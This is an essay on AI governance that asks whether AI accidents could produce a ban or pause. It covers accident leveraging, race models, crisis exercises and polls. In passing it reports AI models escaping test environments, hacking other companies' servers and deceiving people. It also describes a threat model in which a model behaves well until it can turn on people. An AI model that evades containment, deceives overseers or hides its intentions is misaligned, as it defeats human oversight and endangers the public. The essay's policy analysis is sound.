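If accidents can lead to a ban on AI research, preventing an accident may also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined case. In 2030 an AI system can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and developers keep making their systems more powerful. In 2040 they release one that can get past the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. Had the first system destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research that led to the second.

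The philosophers do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids its harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They advise putting more effort into "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or near miss into a ban. They suggest blaming the whole industry instead of a few bad actors. They also think supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer laws that make developers pay for damage afterwards to laws that require a licence before release, because liability laws are less likely to prevent accidents.

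Their model allows a rough estimate of how preventing small accidents could affect humanity's chance of survival. It treats the four routes to survival as layers of protection and multiplies the chances that each fails if the earlier ones have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters, who is especially hopeful about a ban, gives scientific barriers a 5% chance of success, a ban 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%. The chance that humanity does not survive is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 48%. If preventing small accidents lowered the chance of a ban from 30% to 10%, the chance of not surviving would rise to about 62%. To bring it back to 48%, the same safety work would have to raise the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 30%.

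Preventing small failures might also help prevent large ones, because engineers can apply what they learn from the small ones. Sterri and Skjelbred, in their published reply *Automation and Its Discontents*, count this as one of the main attractions of preventing accidents. Whether prevention helps or harms overall then depends on whether those lessons carry over to much more capable systems, and the imagined case simply assumes that they do not.

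The case also leaves out what people learned in 2030. A system that would have destroyed a city if a safety technology had not stopped it is a near miss, and Cappelen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. If so, governments could have imposed a ban after learning how close the city came to destruction. A law requiring developers to publish near misses could preserve much of the warning without the deaths.

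### The reply from Sterri and Skjelbred

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues reply to critics that leveraging begins after an accident and does not support causing one. They also deny that it means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, though they concede in a footnote that it might make accidents more likely.

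That is a good defence of a campaigner who drafts a moratorium bill in case it is needed. It is a weaker defence of a legislator who votes against licensing because licences would prevent too many accidents. That legislator has chosen not to help prevent those accidents.

The other objections are practical. Sterri and Skjelbred expect companies to describe a small accident as a fixable technical glitch, while a nearly fatal one might come too late for anyone to regain control. They also point out that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it as a convincing argument for slowing development. They worry most that there may be no serious warning at all, because a dangerous model might behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on people successfully. The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 shows that at least some systems misbehave while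 people can still stop them, but the most dangerous one might not.

Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on anger over lost jobs, because mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch and labour unions already know how to organise. They suggest that people who want a ban might temporarily support faster automation to strengthen the backlash. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in an industry. They add that discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to give up as companies use it more widely.

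### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore rejects hoping for accidents altogether, because she is trying to prevent disasters and thinks it is callous to wish for one to make campaigning easier. She also doubts that a disaster would have that effect. In her view, it would be a warning only to people who already understand enough about AI to see what it means.

She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story debate whether the patients should have been on life support. People worry less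 about the next incident because they have heard similar news before.

Her disaster is hardly a focusing event in Birkland's terms, since nobody learns what happened until people have stopped paying attention. She could have picked an easier case, such as an agent cutting off a city's electricity and its developer publishing the logs the next day, which would leave much less room for confusion. But Birkland's comparison of disasters gives some support to her choice of a harder one. The *Exxon Valdez* spill did damage that anyone could see. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had intangible effects, and Birkland found that it had less concrete results in a political arena that was already highly polarised. Many AI incidents are likely to be closer to Three Mile Island, because few people can picture an agent breaking into a server.

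Elmore proposes explaining the risk widely before anything happens. She would teach people a general view of the danger and use specific scenarios sparingly, since people may mistake a scenario for a prediction and then fail to recognize an accident that looks different. She argues that campaigners should do this work whether or not a disaster comes, so they have no reason to wait for one.

This is close to accident leveraging in practice, because both consist mostly of preparation. Elmore focuses on the public, whereas Kingdon's theory also calls for a detailed proposal and politicians willing to support it. Even with worried voters, a country could miss its chance if nobody had worked out which training runs to stop or how to check that they had stopped.

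### What the hopeful case predicts

Specifying who should do what, and when, makes the hopeful case easier to test. Cappelen and colleagues set no deadlines, so the timings in the table are rough inferences from how short policy windows are and from the time between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Oil Pollution Act.

| Who responds to a serious incident | What they should do if the hopeful case is right | How soon |
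|---|---|---|
| Journalists and legislators | Give AI accidents far more coverage and debate | Days to weeks |
| Frontier developers, including some that were not involved | Pause training or testing and give the incident as the reason | Weeks |
| Campaigners and companies | Mobilise and fight over what the incident means | Weeks to months |
| Legislators who had ignored or opposed a moratorium | Back a proposal that already exists | Months |
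| A national government | Impose a moratorium | One to two years |
| Rival governments | Agree to limit the capability involved | One to two years, or longer |

Researchers can check the first prediction by counting stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*, as DeLeo and colleagues did to measure attention to diseases. But more attention is weak evidence for the hopeful case, because nearly everyone expects it. New support from former opponents would be much better evidence. For example, five senators who had opposed a moratorium signing the bill and mentioning the incident would be stronger evidence than ten who already wanted one making speeches after it.

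A law that only funds more safety testing would count as a response to an incident but not as a moratorium. Timing alone would not show that an incident caused a halt, since the halt might have come from anger over jobs or a company's worries about its next model. Researchers would also need to look at what officials said and whether the proposal had been gaining support before the incident.

A series of incidents would reveal more than a single one. If experience accumulates as O'Donovan's research suggests, the fifth incident should produce a stronger response than an equally serious first one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to incidents, so on their view the response should weaken.

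Anyone who expects an accident to lead to a moratorium should say beforehand roughly how bad the accident would have to be. Otherwise, they can dismiss any accident that changes nothing as too small.

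## Models and crisis exercises on whether rivals would stop

A developer can accept an accident report and still keep training new models. Suppose a company's AI agent causes a blackout, and the company's executives come to think that a later model could cause a catastrophe. If they stop training, they may lose customers and researchers to rivals, and, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, those rivals will go on creating the same risk. The executives therefore have a good reason to want every developer to stop, but a weaker reason to stop alone.

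Two chief executives described roughly this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study why coordination is so hard using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

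### An illustration with two developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers each decide whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. A developer that races alone gains G, perhaps in extra profits, and one that pauses alone loses G. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. In a catastrophe, each would lose L. The probability of a catastrophe is p if both race, p/2 if only one does, and zero if both pause.

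Whatever the rival does, a developer that races rather than pauses adds pL/2 to its own expected loss from a catastrophe. In return, it gains G if the rival pauses, or avoids losing G if the rival races. Pausing is therefore the better choice in both cases only if pL/2 is greater than G, that is, if p exceeds 2G/L. With G = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 2%.

The table shows what one developer can expect at three levels of risk.

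| One developer's expected result | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −1.05 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both race | −0.1 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose an accident convinces both developers that p is 1% rather than 0.1%. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both still race. Each expects to lose 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The accident does, however, make an agreement to pause worth ten times as much to each developer.

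An accident could also change G. If customers abandoned any company that kept training, G might fall to 0.4 and the threshold to 0.8%, so a risk of 1% would be enough to make both pause. Public anger of the kind described in the hopeful case could therefore stop a race even if developers learned nothing about the danger. But if the accident revealed an agent so capable that every government wanted one, G might rise to 3 and the threshold to 6%.

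The example favors pausing because it assumes that a developer that pauses alone halves the risk. If the two models are equally dangerous, one may be enough to cause the catastrophe. If the full risk p remains when either developer races, a developer that pauses while its rival races gives up G without reducing the risk, so no value of p justifies pausing. If the rival pauses, pausing is worthwhile once pL exceeds G, which happens at p = 1%.

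Above that level, the developers face a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. Pausing is the better bet for a developer if the chance that its rival will pause exceeds G/pL, which is 80% when p is 1.25%, 50% when p is 2%, and 20% when p is 5%. Greater fear lowers the confidence each developer needs. But two developers who are each certain that the other will race will both race even if p is 50%. They need a way to check that the other has stopped, and once pL exceeds G, such verification can do more to bring about a pause than further fear can.

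### Skill, secrecy and the number of rivals

Even developers that never consider stopping can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI.

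The winner's safety level is its chance of success. If that level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/en, or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table applies their formulas to four cases. A maximum skill of 1.5 means the difference between the best and worst possible teams is 1.5 times what a team could gain by abandoning every precaution.

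| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, maximum skill 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, maximum skill 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, maximum skill 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1, maximum skill 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, a large field is likely to produce a very skilled winner that doesn't need to take risks. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does making skill more important, because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

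A race is more dangerous when teams know anyone's skill, even if only their own, than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. An accident report could therefore increase the danger if it showed how capable a competitor's agents had become.

In the model, though, the only accident is the final disaster, no team can refuse to race, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. The hopeful case requires a team to discover that the danger is much greater than it thought and decide that the prize is no longer worth the risk, which cannot happen in this model.

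### When a worse catastrophe changes the choice

In several models published since 2025, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk, as in the second version of the illustration.

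A country that accelerates alone increases its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance, so the extra speed is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is smaller than this, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the extra speed is worth 16. An accident that raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 20 would make mutual restraint stable if they could agree on it, but they might still both accelerate.

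Abraham and her colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and racing until one of them builds AGI. If AGI still seems distant, each country has longer to benefit from ordinary AI and longer to punish the other for breaking an agreement. Restraint can then last if it brings greater benefits along the way than racing does. An accident that frightened both sides could still weaken such an agreement if it made AGI seem close. The model leaves out small accidents, but the researchers suggest an extension in which accelerated development might cause some and public backlash might then reduce G, the advantage of being first.

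Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about warning shots. In his model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI, and both lose D if it fails. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. If its AGI is safe, which has probability π, it receives most of the value V and the other country receives a share S.

Tan compares the result of deploying first with the result of watching the rival deploy. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out. A country therefore prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is, and a warning shot that only makes the catastrophe look worse does not change that preference.

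An accident can speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose that I is 10, the rival gets no share of the prize, and a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If D is 50, the country will deploy once AGI is worth 6.25. If an accident raises its estimate of D to 80, it will deploy once AGI is worth 2.5, because the expected harm from its rival's AGI has risen more than the expected harm from its own.

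The cancellation assumes that somebody will deploy. A country that expects its rival to wait can avoid the catastrophe by waiting too, so D does affect its choice. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun and each side expects the other to accelerate. His result is therefore effectively the same as the case in the illustration where the rival is certain to race.

In his formula, an accident could also matter by lowering both countries' estimate of π. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, AGI would have to be worth twice as much before they deployed it. That would make little practical difference if AGI were worth thousands of times the investment. Tan makes an exception for a warning shot severe enough to lead to financial liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize. If the countries split the prize equally, neither gains anything by going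 first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include both outcomes in one model. They assume that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause carries none. Two states may then face any of four situations:

- In "preemption", both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- In "trust", each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
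- In "safe harmony", both pause because racing is too dangerous.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

Which situation the two states face depends on how bad they think a loss of control would be, how large the winner's advantage is, how far apart they are and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. An accident could move both states from preemption to trust by making a loss of control seem worse. If it frightened only the leader, it might produce subversion. An accident could also encourage racing by convincing both states that superintelligence is possible, because doubt about this makes a pause more attractive in the model.

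Roussel and his colleagues believe that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters from experts and opinion polls. These are only indirect evidence of what governments think, and governments make the choice in the model. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If the team has misread the polls, that would weaken its claim that states are approaching the point where fear makes a pause rational, but not its argument that fear can do so.

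### Whether rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* gives a more hopeful answer than Tan, mainly because firms can react to each other. In its model, each of two firms develops AI until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development never passes a certain ceiling. A firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

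In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that believe the risk is greater stop developing by an earlier point, provided that each firm can see what the other does. In one example, both firms stop by 3.5 units of development time. They would stop by 1.7 units if they believed the risk was twice as high, and immediately if they believed it was four times as high.

If news of a stop travels too slowly, a firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival notices. One possible equilibrium is then that both race forever, which makes disaster certain eventually. Distrust can also prevent a stop. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is irrational and will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or never.

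Better monitoring can make a firm less willing to stop first. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped can keep developing while it waits for confirmation. When both firms reason this way, neither stops. If detection becomes faster still, the incentive to stop returns, so a modest improvement in monitoring may be harmful even if a large one would help.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and resume. Safety research improves at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader goes no more than a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Between these levels, either outcome is possible. An accident that persuaded firms to raise their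 estimate of the risk from low to intermediate would therefore make restraint possible, but not certain. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

In this model, an agent that is too capable for its developer's safety methods stays dangerous even if the developer pauses training of the next one. Hidden models also make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A company that withholds a model from the public after an accident but keeps using it internally may therefore give its rivals little reason to slow down.

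Governments can face the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by secretly advancing. Each will pay for monitoring only up to the amount by which it values mutual restraint over a race. An accident that made the race look worse would increase that amount. Even if the accident didn't frighten either government into stopping alone, it might persuade them to pay for inspections that let both stop.

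According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), those inspections could make an agreement more stable even if they did not detect cheating at once, because they could prevent a cheater from building a large lead. A two-week lead would benefit a cheater much less than a two-year lead.

Tan is less confident that monitoring would keep working. He expects it to calm the race while both countries are far from AGI. But if a country learned that its rival was about to deploy, it might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Armstrong and his co-authors similarly found that teams are less careful when they know how skilled their rivals are. Inspectors might reduce the problem by confirming that training had stopped without revealing how good the models were.

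People do not always behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Unsafe moves also raised the chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers found that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, along with a taste for risk.

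Only the winner risked a setback in that game, so a player could avoid the danger by playing safely. A frontier developer cannot protect itself from a rival's catastrophe this way, so the participants had a reason for caution that real developers may lack. But they also had much less to lose than a company deciding whether to risk a disaster.

### What players do in simulated crises

In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of officials or executives and decide what to do as organisers describe a developing crisis. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longer-running exercises on AI, players represent governments and AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators, drawing on games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, reported that international agreements emerged repeatedly but were hard to make robust, and that unexpected crises could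 sharply change the course of a game. An independent party collected these judgements from the facilitators, and they do not include a count of how often an accident led players to halt development.

RAND has run a larger series, called *Infinite Potential*. Rich Girven, who works on it, reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing, which implies about 13 players per exercise.

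"Robot Insurgency", one of the scenarios in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), concerns a loss of control over AI. Participants prioritized three capabilities: rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. These would help a government survive the incident and deal with the next one, but they would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

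Players took a similar approach in "Viral Uplift". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance, earlier warning and more intelligence gathering among the capabilities from that exercise. Yudkowsky and Soares expected a similar response from AI companies, but the players were preparing a government response and had no AI product to protect, so they were not necessarily seeking better defences to avoid blame.

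*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called "Two Moonshots" that involved the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive US government response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the models' prediction that a bigger prize makes restraint harder, although the participants' views may also have reflected how much time they thought was left.

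European officials took part in similar exercises in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. The organisers wanted to help the officials engage with emerging risks, not to measure how likely a real cabinet would be to order a halt.

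A real incident might also be harder to interpret than the models imply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and the possible discovery of AGI. A player who suspected sabotage might want to protect the company, and one who believed it had built AGI might want to secure it for the government. Both might agree that the incident was dangerous and still not want the company to stop.

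Exercises are good for revealing missing plans, unclear responsibilities and options nobody had considered, but much worse for estimating probabilities. If players had a 30% chance of ordering a halt in each exercise, six exercises would still produce no halt about 12% of the time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, players' backgrounds bias the results in ways that are hard to control for, and games encourage players to act more than people do in reality. Players have two hours and came to make decisions, whereas a cabinet can wait for another report. Players also don't lose an election or billions of dollars if they order a halt.

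Researchers could address some of these problems by running exercises as experiments. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience and varied in what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI capability had no observable effect on their strategy. A similar trial could present half the groups with an attack by a misaligned agent and the other half with an ordinary cyberattack that did the same damage. Researchers could then compare how many groups in each half ordered AI companies to stop training, and how many still did so after learning that a foreign rival would continue.

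## Experiments, polls and forecasts on how people react to accidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, but engineers shut it down before it damages anything important. One legislator may conclude that the next agent could do far worse, while another may decide that the safeguards are good enough because nobody got hurt. We can learn little from crisis exercises about which reaction is more common, since the players have agreed beforehand to treat the event as a crisis. Psychologists have studied the question more directly, though with spacecraft and hurricanes rather than AI.

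### Why a near miss can be reassuring

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people respond when luck helps avert a failure. They suspected that managers count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students and people working for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

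In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do. They showed two groups the same data on failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group perceived less risk and was more willing to take the riskier option.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios that included a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as one that almost happened.

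A developer could truthfully describe the same escape in a reassuring way ("The agent accessed no customer data") or an alarming one ("The agent had a password for a hospital network and the test ended before it used it"). People probably need prompting to interpret it in the alarming way. According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens. Safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

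A harmless escape is reasonable grounds for some reassurance, because it is evidence that escapes are often harmless. But it is also evidence about how often agents escape, and it is a mistake to overlook that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks the yearly chance of an escape is either 2% or 20%, and the chance that an escape causes serious harm is either 10% or 50%. If she considers both values equally likely in each case, she should put the yearly chance of a harmful escape at 11% × 30%, or 3.3%.

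If an agent then escapes and harms nobody, her estimate of the yearly chance of an escape should rise from 11% to about 18%, while her estimate of how often escapes cause harm should fall from 30% to about 24%. Together, these changes raise her estimate of the yearly chance of a harmful escape from 3.3% to about 4.5%, so she should be more worried than before. If she noticed only that nobody was harmed, that combined estimate would fall to 2.7%.

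These studies apply best to cases where luck prevented the harm. Tinsley and colleagues deliberately excluded last-minute rescues, so their findings do not show that people are wrong to feel reassured when a monitoring team catches an agent. However, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether skill or luck prevented the harm, and developers have an obvious reason to credit skill.

A near miss can also change behaviour without changing anyone's private opinion of the risk. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses affected how much insurance people bought and sold when they were uncertain what others would do, but not how individuals valued the risk on their own. A senator might similarly support an AI bill only because she expects voters to be frightened.

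### Testing reactions to AI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave campaigners a real AI incident to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held on four days in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious found a case for safety guardrails that was compelling to conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described OpenAI's model escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people, before turning to possible catastrophes.

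The Hugging Face example may have made the later catastrophes easier to believe, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of the other complaints. Someone who was already angry about data centres might have turned the dial just as far without hearing about the escape. Engagious also tested support for guardrails, which most people would find easier to accept than a halt to development.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions before and after reading a packet about the risks of AI. Some packets used humanlike language for AI systems and others avoided it. The packets were not about an accident, but researchers could use the same method to compare how people react when an accident is described as "the agent wanted to get out" or as "the program left its test environment".

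Talking to people about the danger can change their minds, at least briefly. Researchers surveyed the audience at a public science talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of this risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that this risk should be a global priority.

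People who knew less about the subject before the talk tended to change their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38). If accidents have a similar effect, they should change the general public's estimates more than specialists'. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and half of them began with estimates of at least 50%. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and estimates given right after a talk may not last.

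Nobody seems to have published an experiment that has randomly chosen people read about an AI accident and then measures their support for a pause. It would not be especially hard to run. If 67% of people supported a pause without reading about an accident, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 72%. A third group could read about an ordinary computer failure that did the same damage.

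### Polls before and after the disclosures

Without such an experiment, the obvious alternative is to compare polls from before and after the incidents of July to September 2026. Ideally, both polls would ask the same kind of people the same question. No such pair on support for a pause appears to have been published, so the closest available comparison uses two different pollsters.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports the polling firm's survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. The survey asked about temporarily pausing the development of systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven percent supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. Only 36% supported it strongly.

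In September 2026, after the first disclosures, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported its pause and its ban on superintelligence, while 25% opposed them. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

The incidents may have changed support even though it was 67% in the first poll and 68% in the second. The second question included a permanent ban, which may have put some people off, and one poll sampled likely voters while the other sampled all adults. For example, the incidents could have raised support by five points while the tougher proposal lowered it by four. Even with identical questions, sampling error could hide a real change of about three points.

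The polls are better evidence that support for a pause was already high before any incident. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that about 60% of the public supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. The institute's own survey in October 2025 found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That result is close to Verasight's, which makes it less likely that the campaign group's wording skewed the answers.

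People who support a pause when asked about it alone can still prefer milder measures when offered a choice. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, the month before the first disclosures. A majority favoured measures to make AI deployment safe over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. A politician who wants to respond to an accident without stopping the industry therefore has a popular alternative.

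### A mood that was already worsening

Opinion of AI was getting worse well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so an autumn poll that was more negative than those of earlier years would not show that the incident was responsible.

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. By May, 71% thought AI was developing too quickly and about half thought it was moving faster than they had expected, according to a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*).

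Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade fell from 75% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* adds that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31%. Gallup published its results in late July, so it probably did most of the interviews before people had heard about the escape.

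The most useful baseline may be a two-wave survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. Nearly all the second-wave interviews came before the disclosures. If the centre asks the same questions again, researchers can compare any change with the drift between the first two waves.

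In the first wave, before the incidents, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

People who use AI are less negative about it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 54% of those who had not used AI in the previous month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of the most frequent users. The gap persisted after controlling for factors such as age, party and education. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so the gap does not prove that using AI makes people like it. But it is compatible with the worry of Cappelen and colleagues that AI will become harder to give up as more people rely on it. If so, a halt might meet more resistance after an accident in 2030 than after the same accident in 2026.

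### What the exit poll measured

AI was more prominent in the November 2026 midterm elections, which the Democrats won, than in any previous American election. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many commentators quoted the combined figure of 56%.

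Reports of the poll differ on what the 56% had in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, whereas the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) refers to "AI and data centers". The difference matters because someone can object to a noisy data centre nearby without having any opinion about training runs.

The question also measured how important voters thought the subject was, not which policy they wanted. Someone who welcomed the construction jobs could have called data centres crucial. Such people were probably few, since 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. But opposing a local data centre is different from supporting a national halt to AI training, since the company could build the data centre in another state and train the same model there.

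Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) had asked people about their reasons that August. In their sample of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. They then asked respondents to explain the opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
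| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Together, concerns about the environment, quality of life and bills were about four times as common as distrust of AI. Distrust of AI does not necessarily mean fear of misalignment, although one respondent in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment.

Opposition to data centres is still connected to views of AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed local data centres, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to them. A politician could use anger about data centres to build support for a wider halt. Crowell & Moring note that William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local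 data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

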